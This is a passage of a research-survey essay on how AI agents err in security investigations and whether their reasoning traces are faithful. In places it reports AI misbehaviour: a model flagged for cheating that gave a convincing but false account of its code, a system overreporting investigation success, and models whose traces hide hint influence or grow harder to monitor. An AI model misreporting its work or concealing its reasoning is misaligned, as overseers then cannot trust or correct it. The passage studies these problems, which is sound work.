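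Several teams measured the mistakes in AI investigations in 2026, nearly always by comparing the AI's answers with known correct answers. They didn't test whether readers noticed the mistakes, so we can only infer from the published cases which ones a reader could have seen.

### Mistakes in the text

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a false alarm on a test network. The mail account of the user rebecca.blake had logged in seven times in three minutes. An AI concluded with 0.95 confidence that this was an attack. It argued that the logins were too close together for a person and that nothing it had found so far established a harmless explanation.

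A reader can see the problem without the logs. The argument includes no sign of an attack, such as a run of wrong passwords, and relies on the lack of a proven harmless explanation as evidence of guilt. Mail programs also log in automatically. A second AI made much the same objection, and a third overturned the verdict.

Readers can also see contradictions in the text, such as Claude's changing count of orphaned processes on McMahon's laptop, though a contradiction doesn't prove the verdict false.

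Readers can notice even more easily when the AI reaches no conclusion, which wastes an analyst's time but doesn't mislead anyone. In the experiment by Eilertsen and colleagues, GPT-5-mini correctly identified the attack in all 100 runs once it could search the logs, but answered "uncertain" in all 100 runs on harmless activity.

Most failures of recent models are less obvious. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, March 2026) reports how 11 models answered 229 questions about 25 security incidents. GPT-5 gave up or ran out of turns on 4.4% of the questions and gave a confident wrong answer on 14.9%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 6.8% and 11.5%. Even a low error rate per question can make a whole account unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 82% correct answers per incident but answered every question correctly for only 8 of the 25.

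### Mistakes in the cited records

Some wrong answers are easy for a reader to correct by checking the record. In one case in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), GPT-4 had to identify the user affected by the Qakbot malware and answered "desktop-e7fhjs4$" instead of "damon.bauer". The dollar sign marks an account that belongs to a Windows computer, not a person. A reader who knew this, or who wondered why a user had such an odd name, could have caught the error, but checking only that the name appeared in the logs would not have revealed it.

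A record can also be accurate but irrelevant to the claim. Jajodia and colleagues found that weaker models, when looking for the source of a port scan, picked the address that had sent the most packets of data. But a large download also produces many packets. A port scan tries one network port after another to find a way into a machine, so the sign of a scan is the number of ports tried, not the amount of traffic. A reader has to know this to reject the answer.

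Mistakes also carry over from one step to the next. Jajodia and colleagues list this as the leading cause of failure for both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For example, a model that fails to extract a malicious PDF from recorded network traffic can't properly answer later questions about it. The later answers may agree with one another because they share a mistake, so a reader who checks only the last step could find nothing wrong.

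A single record often isn't enough to prove a claim. One log entry may show that process 4120 created a file, while another shows which program process 4120 was. A report that names the program but cites only the first entry hasn't supported its claim, even if the claim is true. In *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test built from 56 reconstructed attacks, 70% of the attackers' actions required at least two records to establish.

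Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the evidence an AI retrieves is missing from its report's citations. On average across eleven models, the AI retrieved enough records to establish 44.3% of the attackers' actions that could be proven from the logs, but its formal citations were enough to establish only 25.0%. A reader can therefore check every citation, find them all accurate, and still miss much of the evidence the AI retrieved.

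### Accurate records, wrong conclusion

Readers most need local knowledge to catch mistakes in which the AI describes a harmless event accurately but calls it an attack. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) studied these mistakes in detail in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*. Their test, AuditBench, appeared in June 2026 and contains 51 scenarios, 36 with attacks and 15 without. They recorded 25 of the scenarios on their own virtual machines and took the other 26 from OpTC, a large public collection of logs from the US defence research agency DARPA.

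The models had four tasks. The first was triage. In the others, they had to find:

- persistence, or ways for an attacker to keep access
- lateral movement, meaning connections that would give an attacker control of another machine
- exfiltration, meaning the copying of sensitive data to an outside device

Each model received a scenario's logs in sections and rated suspicious events low, medium or high. Only a "high" rating counted as reporting an attack. The table shows the results for the OpTC scenarios and combines the last three tasks, which contained 25 attacker actions.

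| Model | Attacks recognised in triage | Harmless sections flagged in triage | Attacker actions found | Harmless actions reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 (8%) | 6 of 25 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 (8%) | 8 of 25 | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 24 of 145 (17%) | 5 of 25 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 115 of 145 (79%) | 12 of 25 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 116 of 145 (80%) | 12 of 25 | 89 |

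The perfect triage scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that flagged everything would also have scored 5 of 5. A model got credit for an attack if it flagged any section of that attack's logs, and the two Gemini models came close to flagging everything. Lateral movement was the hardest task, and no model found more than 7 of the 19 instances.

The results also depended on the data. On the researchers' own recordings, Llama 4 Maverick made no triage mistakes when given logs in a condensed format. All five models date from 2025. *HIDBench* (2026) tested the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on similar logs, and their scores also varied widely from one dataset to another.

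Most false alarms in AuditBench were mistakes that only one or two of the five models made. With the condensed logs, there were 350 of these, and 19 false alarms that four or all five models raised. Anand and colleagues checked the explanations for those 19 against the logs. In 18 cases, the reasoning relied heavily on the names of things such as files, programs and scheduled tasks, and in 17 it relied on the order of events.

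Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both raised a false alarm about a scheduled task called "clear_logs", which ran a file called DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat with the highest privileges on the machine. Gemini 2.5 Pro called the task's name "the most damning evidence", and GPT-5 wrote that the file's name implied the deletion of security log archives. Both models had read the names correctly, but OpTC's creators had labelled the activity harmless. The task's purpose could plausibly have been harmless, such as deleting old archives to free disk space.

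Such an explanation can fit the logs and still be wrong, because the logs show only that something with that name ran. Whether the name points to an attack depends on how often attackers and administrators use names like it. Suppose such a name appears in 20% of alerts about real attacks and 1% of alerts about harmless activity. At the rate Ndichu and colleagues cite, a million alerts would include about 100 real attacks, 20 of them with the name, and about 10,000 harmless alerts with the name. An alert with the name would be about twenty times as likely as the average alert to be a real attack, but the chance would still be only about 1 in 500.

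The order of events has the same weakness. In another shared false alarm, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged as suspicious that Explorer had started Windows' script runner, which had then run a file called invis.vbs. Explorer is the ordinary Windows desktop, and double-clicking a script would produce the same sequence. GPT-5 mini cited the names of other scripts nearby, such as login_keys_64bit.bat, as strong evidence of password theft. The logs recorded that the scripts had run but not their contents. Someone with access to the machine could have opened the files, as McMahon did when he had Claude print the malicious code.

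A reader can see from the text that an argument depends on a name, but usually can't tell from it whether the conclusion is false. Whoever set up the task is most likely to know, but may have no security training. For 4 of the 19 cases, Anand and colleagues thought that even security teams might disagree without outside information. These cases included switching off system integrity checks and changing Outlook's spam settings.

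Anand and colleagues focused more on false alarms than on attacks the models missed, partly because a missed attack often leaves no explanation to examine. They also gave the models the relevant logs, so the models didn't have to find them.

### Searches that never ran

Tsegai and colleagues tested that decision in October 2026 with a benchmark called ALERT-BENCH. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network into Wazuh, a system that collects logs and makes them searchable. The AI received one alert at a time, chose its own searches and either closed the alert or escalated it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from an attack, mostly from scans of a website for hidden pages and weaknesses.

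The researchers tried five ways of organising the work, all with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest, which ran up to three searches and then gave a verdict, did best but still closed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). The worst, which wrote and answered questions to check its own verdict and then revised it, closed 158 (70.2%).

Finding nothing often led the AI to close the alert, even though an empty result shows only that nothing matched that search. ReAct, an approach that uses each search result to choose the next search, closed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which no search returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did.

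But empty searches can't be the whole explanation, because 391 of the 602 wrongly closed investigations across the five approaches had retrieved at least one record. Attacks that leave few traces may also be harder to recognise in any case, which would explain part of the difference. The AI didn't compensate by searching more, though. In four of the five approaches, it made fewer successful searches before closing an alert than before escalating one.

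Reviewing its own work usually made the AI less accurate. The approach based on checking questions changed 157 verdicts, correcting 25 and making 132 correct ones wrong. When the AI instead criticised its own verdict, it corrected 16 and made 79 wrong. Most changes in the second approach involved no new records, so the AI was mainly reinterpreting what it had already seen.

On a second test network, an AI missed an attack in an investigation that looked complete. The attacker had requested many guessed page addresses from a web server to find out which existed. The alert was for one of those requests, and the AI searched for that exact address. The attacker had tried it only once, so the search returned only the original alert. Searching for all requests from the same sender would probably have revealed the attack. The report's evidence was accurate, and two other AIs that reviewed it agreed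 with the verdict. To catch the mistake, a human reader would have needed to see the search term and know that attackers guess addresses in bulk.

The software around a model can also cut a search short. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* describes a case involving the Gozi malware in which the system passed the model only the ten most common values of each kind, so it dropped the eleventh address the attackers used to control infected machines. A firm that blocked the ten listed addresses would have left that one open. A better model wouldn't have helped, because the address never reached it. A reader could have noticed only that the list stopped at exactly ten.

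As a remedy, Tsegai and colleagues propose AIDA, which divides the work among several AIs. The first chooses the searches and commits to a verdict. The second sees the evidence but not the first one's private reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. The third decides the case or sends it back for more searches. It may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the investigation is complete enough. On the same 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks (3.1%) and escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts.

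Better searching seems to have mattered more than the debate. In a smaller test with 300 alerts, the first AI working alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, as many as the full system. Adding the other two reduced the false alarms from five to one, too small a difference to be sure about. In the main test, the third AI never sent a case back. It overturned 31 verdicts, all of them false alarms like the one about rebecca.blake's mail, so reviewing the argument and its evidence recovered no missed attacks.

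It is less clear why the first AI searched better. The researchers had refined its instructions on 170 other alerts from the same network, which may have helped. But AIDA also caught 19 of 20 attack alerts on the second network, where they changed nothing.

Current models would probably miss fewer attacks than GPT-4.1 did. In the study by Jajodia and colleagues, GPT-5 correctly judged 132 of 135 alerts. But GPT-5 also received a recording of the relevant network traffic, so it didn't have to work out which records to look for.

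Recognising an attack also doesn't guarantee a complete response. *SecRespond* (2026) tested how models respond to a break-in. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at or near the maximum for detection, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores for planning the response ranged from zero to full marks. A gap in such a plan can be as hard to see as the one in Claude's list for McMahon.

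### Logs that never arrived

Sometimes the evidence isn't in the logs, so no search would find it. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied investigations at the SOC of a large internet company, where 11.4% of cases had gaps in their logs. The company deleted old logs to save space, and its software filtered out or merged some of the many file activity records. External devices were hard to monitor, and attackers sometimes erased traces of their activity. Converting logs to a standard format can also remove signs of an attack, and *Beyond Collection* (2026) measures this loss.

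In one case, Python had contacted a malicious address. The attack had begun with a download called Revit.zip, misleadingly named after a well-known program for designing buildings. A text document inside it was renamed as a Python script and run, but the logs contained no record of Python running that script. Tracing the recorded links backwards led only to Explorer, the Windows desktop. An investigation could have stopped there, with accurate records but a harmless-looking origin. The remaining clue was the renaming, which appeared in the text of another command.

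When the evidence is gone, an investigation should conclude that nobody can tell how the attack began. Li and colleagues selected 25 such cases in which the company's earlier AI system had reported success. They reran the system three times on these cases, using the model DeepSeek-V3.1, and it again reported success in 22, 18 and 17 of them. These rates are higher than normal because the researchers chose cases that the system had already got wrong. But a manual audit in January 2026 found that the system had succeeded in 64.7% of its investigations, fewer than it had reported.

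Li and colleagues' replacement, SherAgent, uses stricter search templates and fixed conditions for declaring success. With the same model, it reported success in only two or three of the 25 cases. Expired logs accounted for 61.8% of the remaining incorrect or failed investigations, and unsupported guesses by the model accounted for 3.6%.

Wang and colleagues offer a way to separate the reasons why an attacker's action may be missing from a report. Suppose an attacker took 40 actions and the logs could prove 30 of them. The AI retrieved enough evidence for 15 and cited enough for 9. The share of all the actions that the report supports is then:

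30/40 × 15/30 × 9/15 = 9/40, or 22.5%

The first fraction reflects missing logs, the second inadequate searching, and the third incomplete citation. These problems have different remedies, but a reader who sees only the nine supported actions can't tell how many others there were or why they are missing.

Removing logs can also make the AI overlook evidence that remains. When Wang and colleagues removed the network logs and kept those from individual computers, the reports no longer supported 35.5% of the actions they had supported before, even though the remaining logs could still prove them. The overall share of provable actions that the reports supported fell by only 1.6 percentage points, because newly supported actions offset most of the loss.

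"No sign of an attack" can therefore mean that a complete log contained nothing suspicious, or that the search failed, the log had expired or the machine never sent one. Checking for routine events can sometimes reveal the difference. If the firm in Ghent searched Tuesday's mail log and couldn't find even the bookkeeper's logins, its owner would have good reason to think records were missing. Finding those logins would show that some records had arrived, but not that all had.

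### Which mistakes leave a visible sign

| Mistake | Visible sign, if any | What a reader needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or contradictory argument | Suspicion without any sign of an attack, or figures that change | Careful reading and everyday knowledge |
| Misread or irrelevant record | The record doesn't support the claim | Access to the record and knowledge of what its entries mean |
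| Too few records cited | The claim goes further than its citation | An idea of what would prove the claim |
| Early mistake carried forward | Often none in the later steps | The records behind the first step |
| Harmless activity taken for an attack | Heavy reliance on names or the order of events | Knowledge of what the organisation normally runs |
| Search missing or too narrow | An empty result, a list that stops at a round number, or nothing | Knowledge of attacks and of the available logs |
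| Log missing | Sometimes a gap in routine events, often nothing | Knowledge of which logs should exist, and sometimes evidence that no longer does |

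## Does the reasoning trace show how the AI reached its verdict?

Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the name of the "clear_logs" task, apparently as its reason for reporting an attack. But Anand and colleagues had only the model's explanation as evidence that the name affected the verdict. To test this, someone would have to rename the task, run the model again on otherwise identical logs and see whether it still reported an attack. If it did, the verdict hadn't depended on the name.

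Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it reports what actually influenced the answer. A faithful trace can still be wrong. The scoring rules of *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test of such traces, count a flawed argument as faithful if the model reasoned that way. If an AI cleared the Lisbon login because of its timing and said so, its trace would be faithful even though the argument was poor.

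### What products show as reasoning

Products use the word "reasoning" for several different texts. None of them is the same as the record of what the AI searched for.

| Text or record | Where it comes from | Who sees it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | The model writes it before its answer | People who run open models such as DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss |
| Summary | Another model, often a cheaper one, condenses the raw trace | Users of the leading OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models |
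| Later justification | A model writes it once there is an answer to defend | Anyone who asks an AI to explain its answer |
| Tool-call record | Software stores each search or command and its result | Depends on the product |

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) draws much the same distinctions between the texts to study how each affects readers. A summary can leave out much of the reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude's summaries were about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning, in which the answer sometimes appeared before its derivation. A justification written after the verdict can't have influenced it, though it may still be a good argument.

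Security products differ in what they show users. The security company CrowdStrike has trained a triage model whose own reasoning trace is meant for analysts to read. The Google and Microsoft agents show an explanation and the steps taken. A user can't tell from an explanation's wording whether it condenses the raw trace or a model wrote it afterwards.

The tool-call record is more dependable evidence of what the AI did. A tool call is a request from the model to other software, for example to search a log, and that software can store the request and the result without relying on the model. If the Lisbon report claims that the bookkeeper's mailbox has no forwarding rules, the record shows whether the AI ever opened the mailbox settings and what it got back. In the case where the AI searched for one guessed web address and missed the rest, the record would also show the search term. It doesn't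 show why the AI chose a search or how it interpreted the result. A list of steps that the model wrote into its report is only more narration, so it matters whether a product copies its timeline from the stored record.

An AI's account of its programming work can be convincing but wrong. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post about a few days of tests, peralice (2026) describes reviewing runs in which an automatic grader had flagged Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating. The model's account of its work was so convincing that peralice first suspected the grader was wrong. But the numbers in the code differed slightly from those in the account, and the difference changed what the solution did. peralice calls the findings very tentative.

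This may be getting less common. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the slightly older Fable 5.1 and its twin, Mythos 5.1, reports that they make fewer false claims of completed work than previous models did. But someone checking a single report still has to compare its account with the record.

### Testing faithfulness with a hint

The standard test of faithfulness changes one thing in the AI's input. Suppose researchers give an AI the Lisbon alert and it answers "malicious". They run it again with the same logs and one added sentence: "A senior analyst believes this login is benign." This time it answers "benign". The added sentence is the only difference, so it probably changed the verdict. The second trace passes if it includes the analyst's opinion as a reason. It fails if it cites only the matching laptop, because the AI had the same laptop record the first time and answered "malicious".

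If the verdict stays the same, the researchers exclude the case, because they have no sign of an influence that the trace should have mentioned. A faithfulness rate is therefore a share of the cases in which the hint changed the verdict, not of all traces.

The best-known early results for reasoning models come from Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), which tested how often models acknowledge a hint about the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which repeated the test on 12 open models, most of them newer. Those 12 models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, mostly academic ones, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation,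 and that it came from an answer key obtained without permission.

Text hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of those that contained one. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those 10,276 runs, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. So in roughly one in ten of all runs with a text hint, the hint changed the answer and the trace didn't acknowledge it.

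Traces acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of cases when it was a stolen answer key, 53.9% when it came from a professor and only 35.5% when it was the model's supposed earlier answer. The last figure is a concern for security software that passes a first verdict to a later step, though exam questions are very different from security alerts. Young also cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a trace may be least complete when a hint has steered the AI towards the right answer.

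I would be wary of any single percentage here.

 

Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double the earlier result. Young suggests that more explicit hints, an updated model or a more generous judge could explain the gap. Scoring the same 10,276 traces a second way gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%.

A reader who sees only the final answer misses most of the acknowledgements. A rougher count based on keywords found one in about 87.5% of the raw traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this to mean that models suppress what they have recognised, but final answers may omit the acknowledgements because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

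Researchers also test the trace by deleting or corrupting a step and checking whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't need that step. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which such changes no longer affected the answer after about 70% to 85% of the trace.

### Newer models write less down

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains similar tests of Astra, a model released in September 2026. A second AI, GPT-5.6 Sol, received Astra's trace, actions or both, then answered a question about what Astra had done. In some tasks, the question was whether an inserted hint had influenced Astra's answer.

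This AI reader got less information from Astra's traces than from Sol's own, mainly because Astra's were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. The difference mostly disappeared among longer traces, but it remained in two sets of tasks. In both sets, the hint shifted Astra's answers while the trace contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". In one set, about health questions and patients' opinions, Astra's final answers mentioned the hint more often than Sol's did, though. So it is sometimes worth checking the final answer for an influence that the trace leaves out.

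OpenAI expects the trend to continue. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that as the underlying models improve, they can do more without written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 unusually able to control what appears in its reasoning text, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. This ability doesn't show that the model shapes its reasoning text in ordinary work.

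### Training a triage model to sound like an analyst

CrowdStrike's own account of its triage model, a technology it sells, shows how a reasoning trace can acquire its style. In *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, the company promises an "auditable" rationale that analysts can evaluate. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) explain how they trained the model to write one.

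Khanna and colleagues first used an automatic search to find the best instructions for the AI. When they optimized only for correct verdicts, accuracy reached about 87.5%, but the instructions contained rigid rules, such as calling an alert benign if the program scored at least 70 for how common it was. They considered the rules brittle and the resulting traces unhelpful to analysts, so they added an AI judge that scored the instructions on qualities such as encouraging reasoning and using many parts of the alert. Accuracy with the new instructions was 72.0%.

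Next, the model practised on its own traces that had led to correct verdicts. For alerts it got wrong, a model received the correct verdict and had to write an argument for it. At first, it often wrote that the answer had been provided. Khanna and colleagues then wrote more detailed instructions and had an AI judge keep only the arguments that read as "genuine independent analysis". A trace can therefore sound independent because the researchers selected for arguments that sounded that way.

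In the third stage, the model earned a reward only if its response had the right format and the right verdict, whether or not the trace was faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a study in which training of this general kind lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without hurting accuracy. That may or may not have happened at CrowdStrike, which mainly measured whether verdicts were right. The finished model scored 87.7% on a sample of the alerts used to tune it, about the same as the rigid rules, and 82.6% on later alerts. A crude trace such as "common program, so benign" might have described more accurately how the model decided.

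The fourth stage is the best argument for these traces. Khanna and colleagues trained a second model to read the alert, the trace and the verdict and estimate whether the verdict was correct. With its help, the system confidently identified 64.8% of harmless alerts, compared with 21.8% for a model trained to give verdicts without reasoning. They credit the richer signal in the trace, but the simpler system also had no second model to assess its verdicts, so the comparison doesn't show how much the trace itself helped. On the later alerts, 9.2% of those the full system confidently called harmless were malicious, against a target of 2%.

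### What a checker can conclude

An unfaithful trace can still contain a good argument. Suppose the senior analyst's opinion decided the Lisbon verdict, and the trace mentions only the laptop and the conference. The trace misreports how the AI reached its verdict, but a checker can still consult the equipment list and the calendar. If both records are accurate, they support "benign" regardless of what led the AI to that verdict. A checker may conclude from a sound trace that the verdict is well supported, provided that the records are as described and nothing important is missing.

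A flawed trace shows that the stated argument fails, but not whether the verdict is wrong. The arguments about the rebecca.blake alarm and the login excused by working hours were both bad, but only the verdict on the login was right. It makes sense to look for better evidence before accepting or reversing the verdict.

A checker can learn more from what a trace contains than from what it leaves out. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitoring traces misses some misbehaviour but is still worth doing alongside other safety methods. OpenAI's tests support this view. An AI reader that could see the trace did substantially better than one that saw only actions. If the AI writes in its trace that it couldn't open the mailbox settings and assumed they were fine, a checker has a specific gap to investigate. The tool-call record might show the failed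 request, but not the assumption.

The evidence from security work is thinner. *Hey GPT-OSS, looks like you got it* (Michelet, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) examined raw traces from 60 runs of a small gpt-oss model on four digital-forensics tasks, including a suspected attacker's command history and a timeline of a possible data theft. It found that the traces helped with understanding and validating the answers at the medium reasoning setting, though often only to a limited degree. Higher settings didn't improve the answers.

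Omissions are the hardest part of a trace to interpret. If the Lisbon trace never mentions forwarding rules, the AI may have skipped the check or done it without writing about it. The checker can find out which from the tool-call record. If the trace never mentions the senior analyst's opinion, the record can confirm at most that the AI received it. To learn whether the opinion affected the verdict, the checker would have to remove it from the AI's input and rerun the investigation, preferably several times because the verdict can also change by chance between runs.

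## Does reading the reasoning help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

A reasoning trace could be worth reading even if it is an inaccurate account of how the AI reached its answer, as long as it helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Researchers have run several experiments since late 2025 to test whether it does, but none of those discussed here used a security investigation. Their participants judged AI answers to science exam questions, school arithmetic, logic puzzles and moral questions about photographs.

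This material is very different from a server log, but it lets researchers control how much a reader can check. Some participants faced problems they were unlikely to solve, while others read short chains of simple steps.

### Readers who could not solve the problem

Palod and colleagues wanted readers who could follow an explanation but couldn't work out the answer themselves, so they recruited high-school graduates online and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. One problem asked which of four formulas gave the value of an integral. A high-school graduate might recognise most of the terms in an explanation of the solution without knowing whether the calculation was correct.

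The model DeepSeek-R1 had already answered the problems. Each participant judged eight of its answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement on top of a $3 payment. Five groups of about 25 people saw different material:

- the answer only
- the answer and DeepSeek-R1's raw trace
- the answer and a summary of the trace, written by a cheaper model
- the answer and a one-sided justification
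- the answer and arguments on both sides

A second DeepSeek model wrote the one-sided justifications and the two-sided arguments, and its instructions were the same whether DeepSeek-R1's answer was right or wrong. When the answer was wrong, the second model therefore had to argue in the one-sided justification that it was correct.

Palod and colleagues published the share of right answers that each group accepted, along with its overall accuracy. Those two figures are enough to work out wrong acceptance. Because half the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Rearranging gives:

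wrong acceptance = 1 + right answers accepted − 2 × accuracy

For the group that read raw traces, this is 1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604 = 0.552, or about 55%.

| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 7.6 |
| Raw trace | 76.0% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 20.8 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 56.2% | 52.2% | 12.4 |
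| One-sided justification | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58.4% | 16.6 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 60.4% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Another table in the same work gives wrong acceptance directly, and it never differs from these results by more than about 1.2 points.

No group did well. The best two groups reached 60% accuracy, and random guessing would have given 50%. Even people shown arguments on both sides accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

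Most users of the leading models see summaries, which seemed to help less here than the raw traces, though the difference could easily be chance. The summary for the integral problem shows one possible reason. It explained the opening step, then skipped to the result with the phrase "After performing the necessary calculations". Readers of the summary couldn't check those calculations, which the raw trace set out line by line.

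### Did the traces inform or only persuade?

In Palod and colleagues' study, acceptance of right answers rose by 15 points when people saw a trace, while acceptance of wrong answers rose by 2 points on the derived figures and not at all on the published ones. If a trace merely made people more willing to say yes, both should have risen by similar amounts. The paper concludes that traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative", because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, but its figures don't support this for traces.

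They also say that arguments on both sides were the only format that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones was just as wide with a raw trace. The trace mainly helped people accept right answers, while the two-sided arguments also helped them reject wrong ones. Someone who mainly fears missing an attack would prefer help rejecting wrong answers.

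A third claim, which Palod and colleagues make in their introduction, is that traces increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in their results, false trust was lower with a trace (41.9%) than with the answer only (47.3%), which was the highest of the five figures. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge.

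However, the experiment is too small to show that the traces helped. Each group's rate of accepting wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements. The 95% confidence interval for that rate, roughly the range of true values that would fit the data, is 44% to 63% for the group that saw traces and 44% to 64% for the group that saw only answers. A simple calculation that treats every judgement as independent puts the rise in accepted right answers between 2 and 28 points. It puts the increase in the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers between −4 and 34 points, a range that includes no improvement. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because each person made eight judgements.

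There is better support for the worry about persuasion in what people said about individual traces. After judging each answer, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached it. The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the underlying counts for the trace group:

| Reader's opinion of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
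|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

When readers found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer and did hardly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They did much better when they found the trace unhelpful, perhaps because a muddled trace was a real sign that the model was having trouble.

This is hard to interpret because people rated the trace after deciding about the answer. Some may have called the trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion. Either way, people's feeling that they understood the AI was poor evidence that it was right. They felt this most often when they read the one-sided justifications, even though another model had written them (83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the raw traces).

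Knowing the subject helped more than any explanation. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it given time, or couldn't solve the problem. Among those who saw only the AI's answer, accuracy was 80% when they said they knew the solution and 47% for each of the other two responses. Part of that difference may be due to problem difficulty, since people are more likely to know the solutions to easy problems.

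For problems that people said they couldn't solve, accuracy was 59% with a trace and 57% with either a summary or arguments on both sides. It was 51% with a one-sided justification and 47% with the answer alone. This is some sign that explanations help the readers who depend on them most, but even with a trace, people got about two judgements in five wrong.

### Arguments for and against

The group that saw only answers and the group that saw arguments on both sides each accepted 110 of 192 answers, so seeing both sides didn't make people suspicious of everything. The first group accepted 58 right answers and 52 wrong ones, compared with 65 and 45 in the second. The whole improvement was seven more right answers accepted and seven fewer wrong ones.

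In Palod and colleagues' regression, people were more accurate with the two-sided format than with the answer alone, and they accepted wrong answers less often than with the one-sided justification. Both differences were larger than chance would readily explain. Simpler comparisons of the same data give weaker support. Accuracy was 7.3 points higher than with the answer alone, but the interval ran from −2.6 to 17.0, and the interval for the comparison with one-sided justifications also includes zero. The format is promising, but someone should repeat the experiment with many more people before a company redesigns its reports around it.

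DeepSeek-R1 answered the integral problem correctly, for example. The argument for its answer set out the standard method. The argument against it listed possible mistakes: misapplying a symmetry rule, making a sign error that would lead to option B, and forgetting to halve the result, which would produce a value not on the list. It included no claim that DeepSeek-R1 had made any of them. The model writing the objections had to produce some whether or not the answer was wrong, so their presence was not evidence of an error.

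Someone who knows calculus could use those objections as a checklist, but other readers would learn only that mistakes are possible and would have to judge which side sounded stronger.

In a security investigation, the value of an objection would likewise depend on whether the reader could act on it. Suppose the report on the Lisbon login included the objection that a device identifier shows which laptop was used but not who used it. The bookkeeper could think back to where her laptop was at the time. If the objection were instead that an attacker might forge the identifier, she couldn't tell how likely that was.

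### Readers who could check each step

Readers do far better with short, simple traces. Suppose a shop receives four boxes of six lamps and finds five lamps broken. To count the unbroken lamps, an AI writes that 4 × 6 = 24 and that 24 − 5 = 21. Anyone who remembers school arithmetic can find the mistake in the second step without trusting the AI.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) used material of roughly this difficulty. GPT-5 wrote traces averaging about four steps for arithmetic problems, logic puzzles, and factual questions that came with the source passages needed to answer them. Lim and colleagues planted a single error in some of the traces, either a wrong calculation or a false premise.

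The 50 participants came from courses at Oregon State University. For the error-finding task, each received one problem and read traces for it in six formats, some intact and some with an error. They marked the step that contained the error, said there was none, or said they couldn't tell.

The formats arranged the reasoning differently. A plain trace went through the problem step by step. Plan-and-Solve wrote a plan and then carried it out, and Least-to-Most split the problem into smaller questions. Buffer of Thoughts adapted a stored template for similar problems. Of the other two, one gave a direct answer with little reasoning, and the other showed several attempts and the answer most of them reached.

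| Format | Flawed traces noticed | Right step marked | False alarms | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
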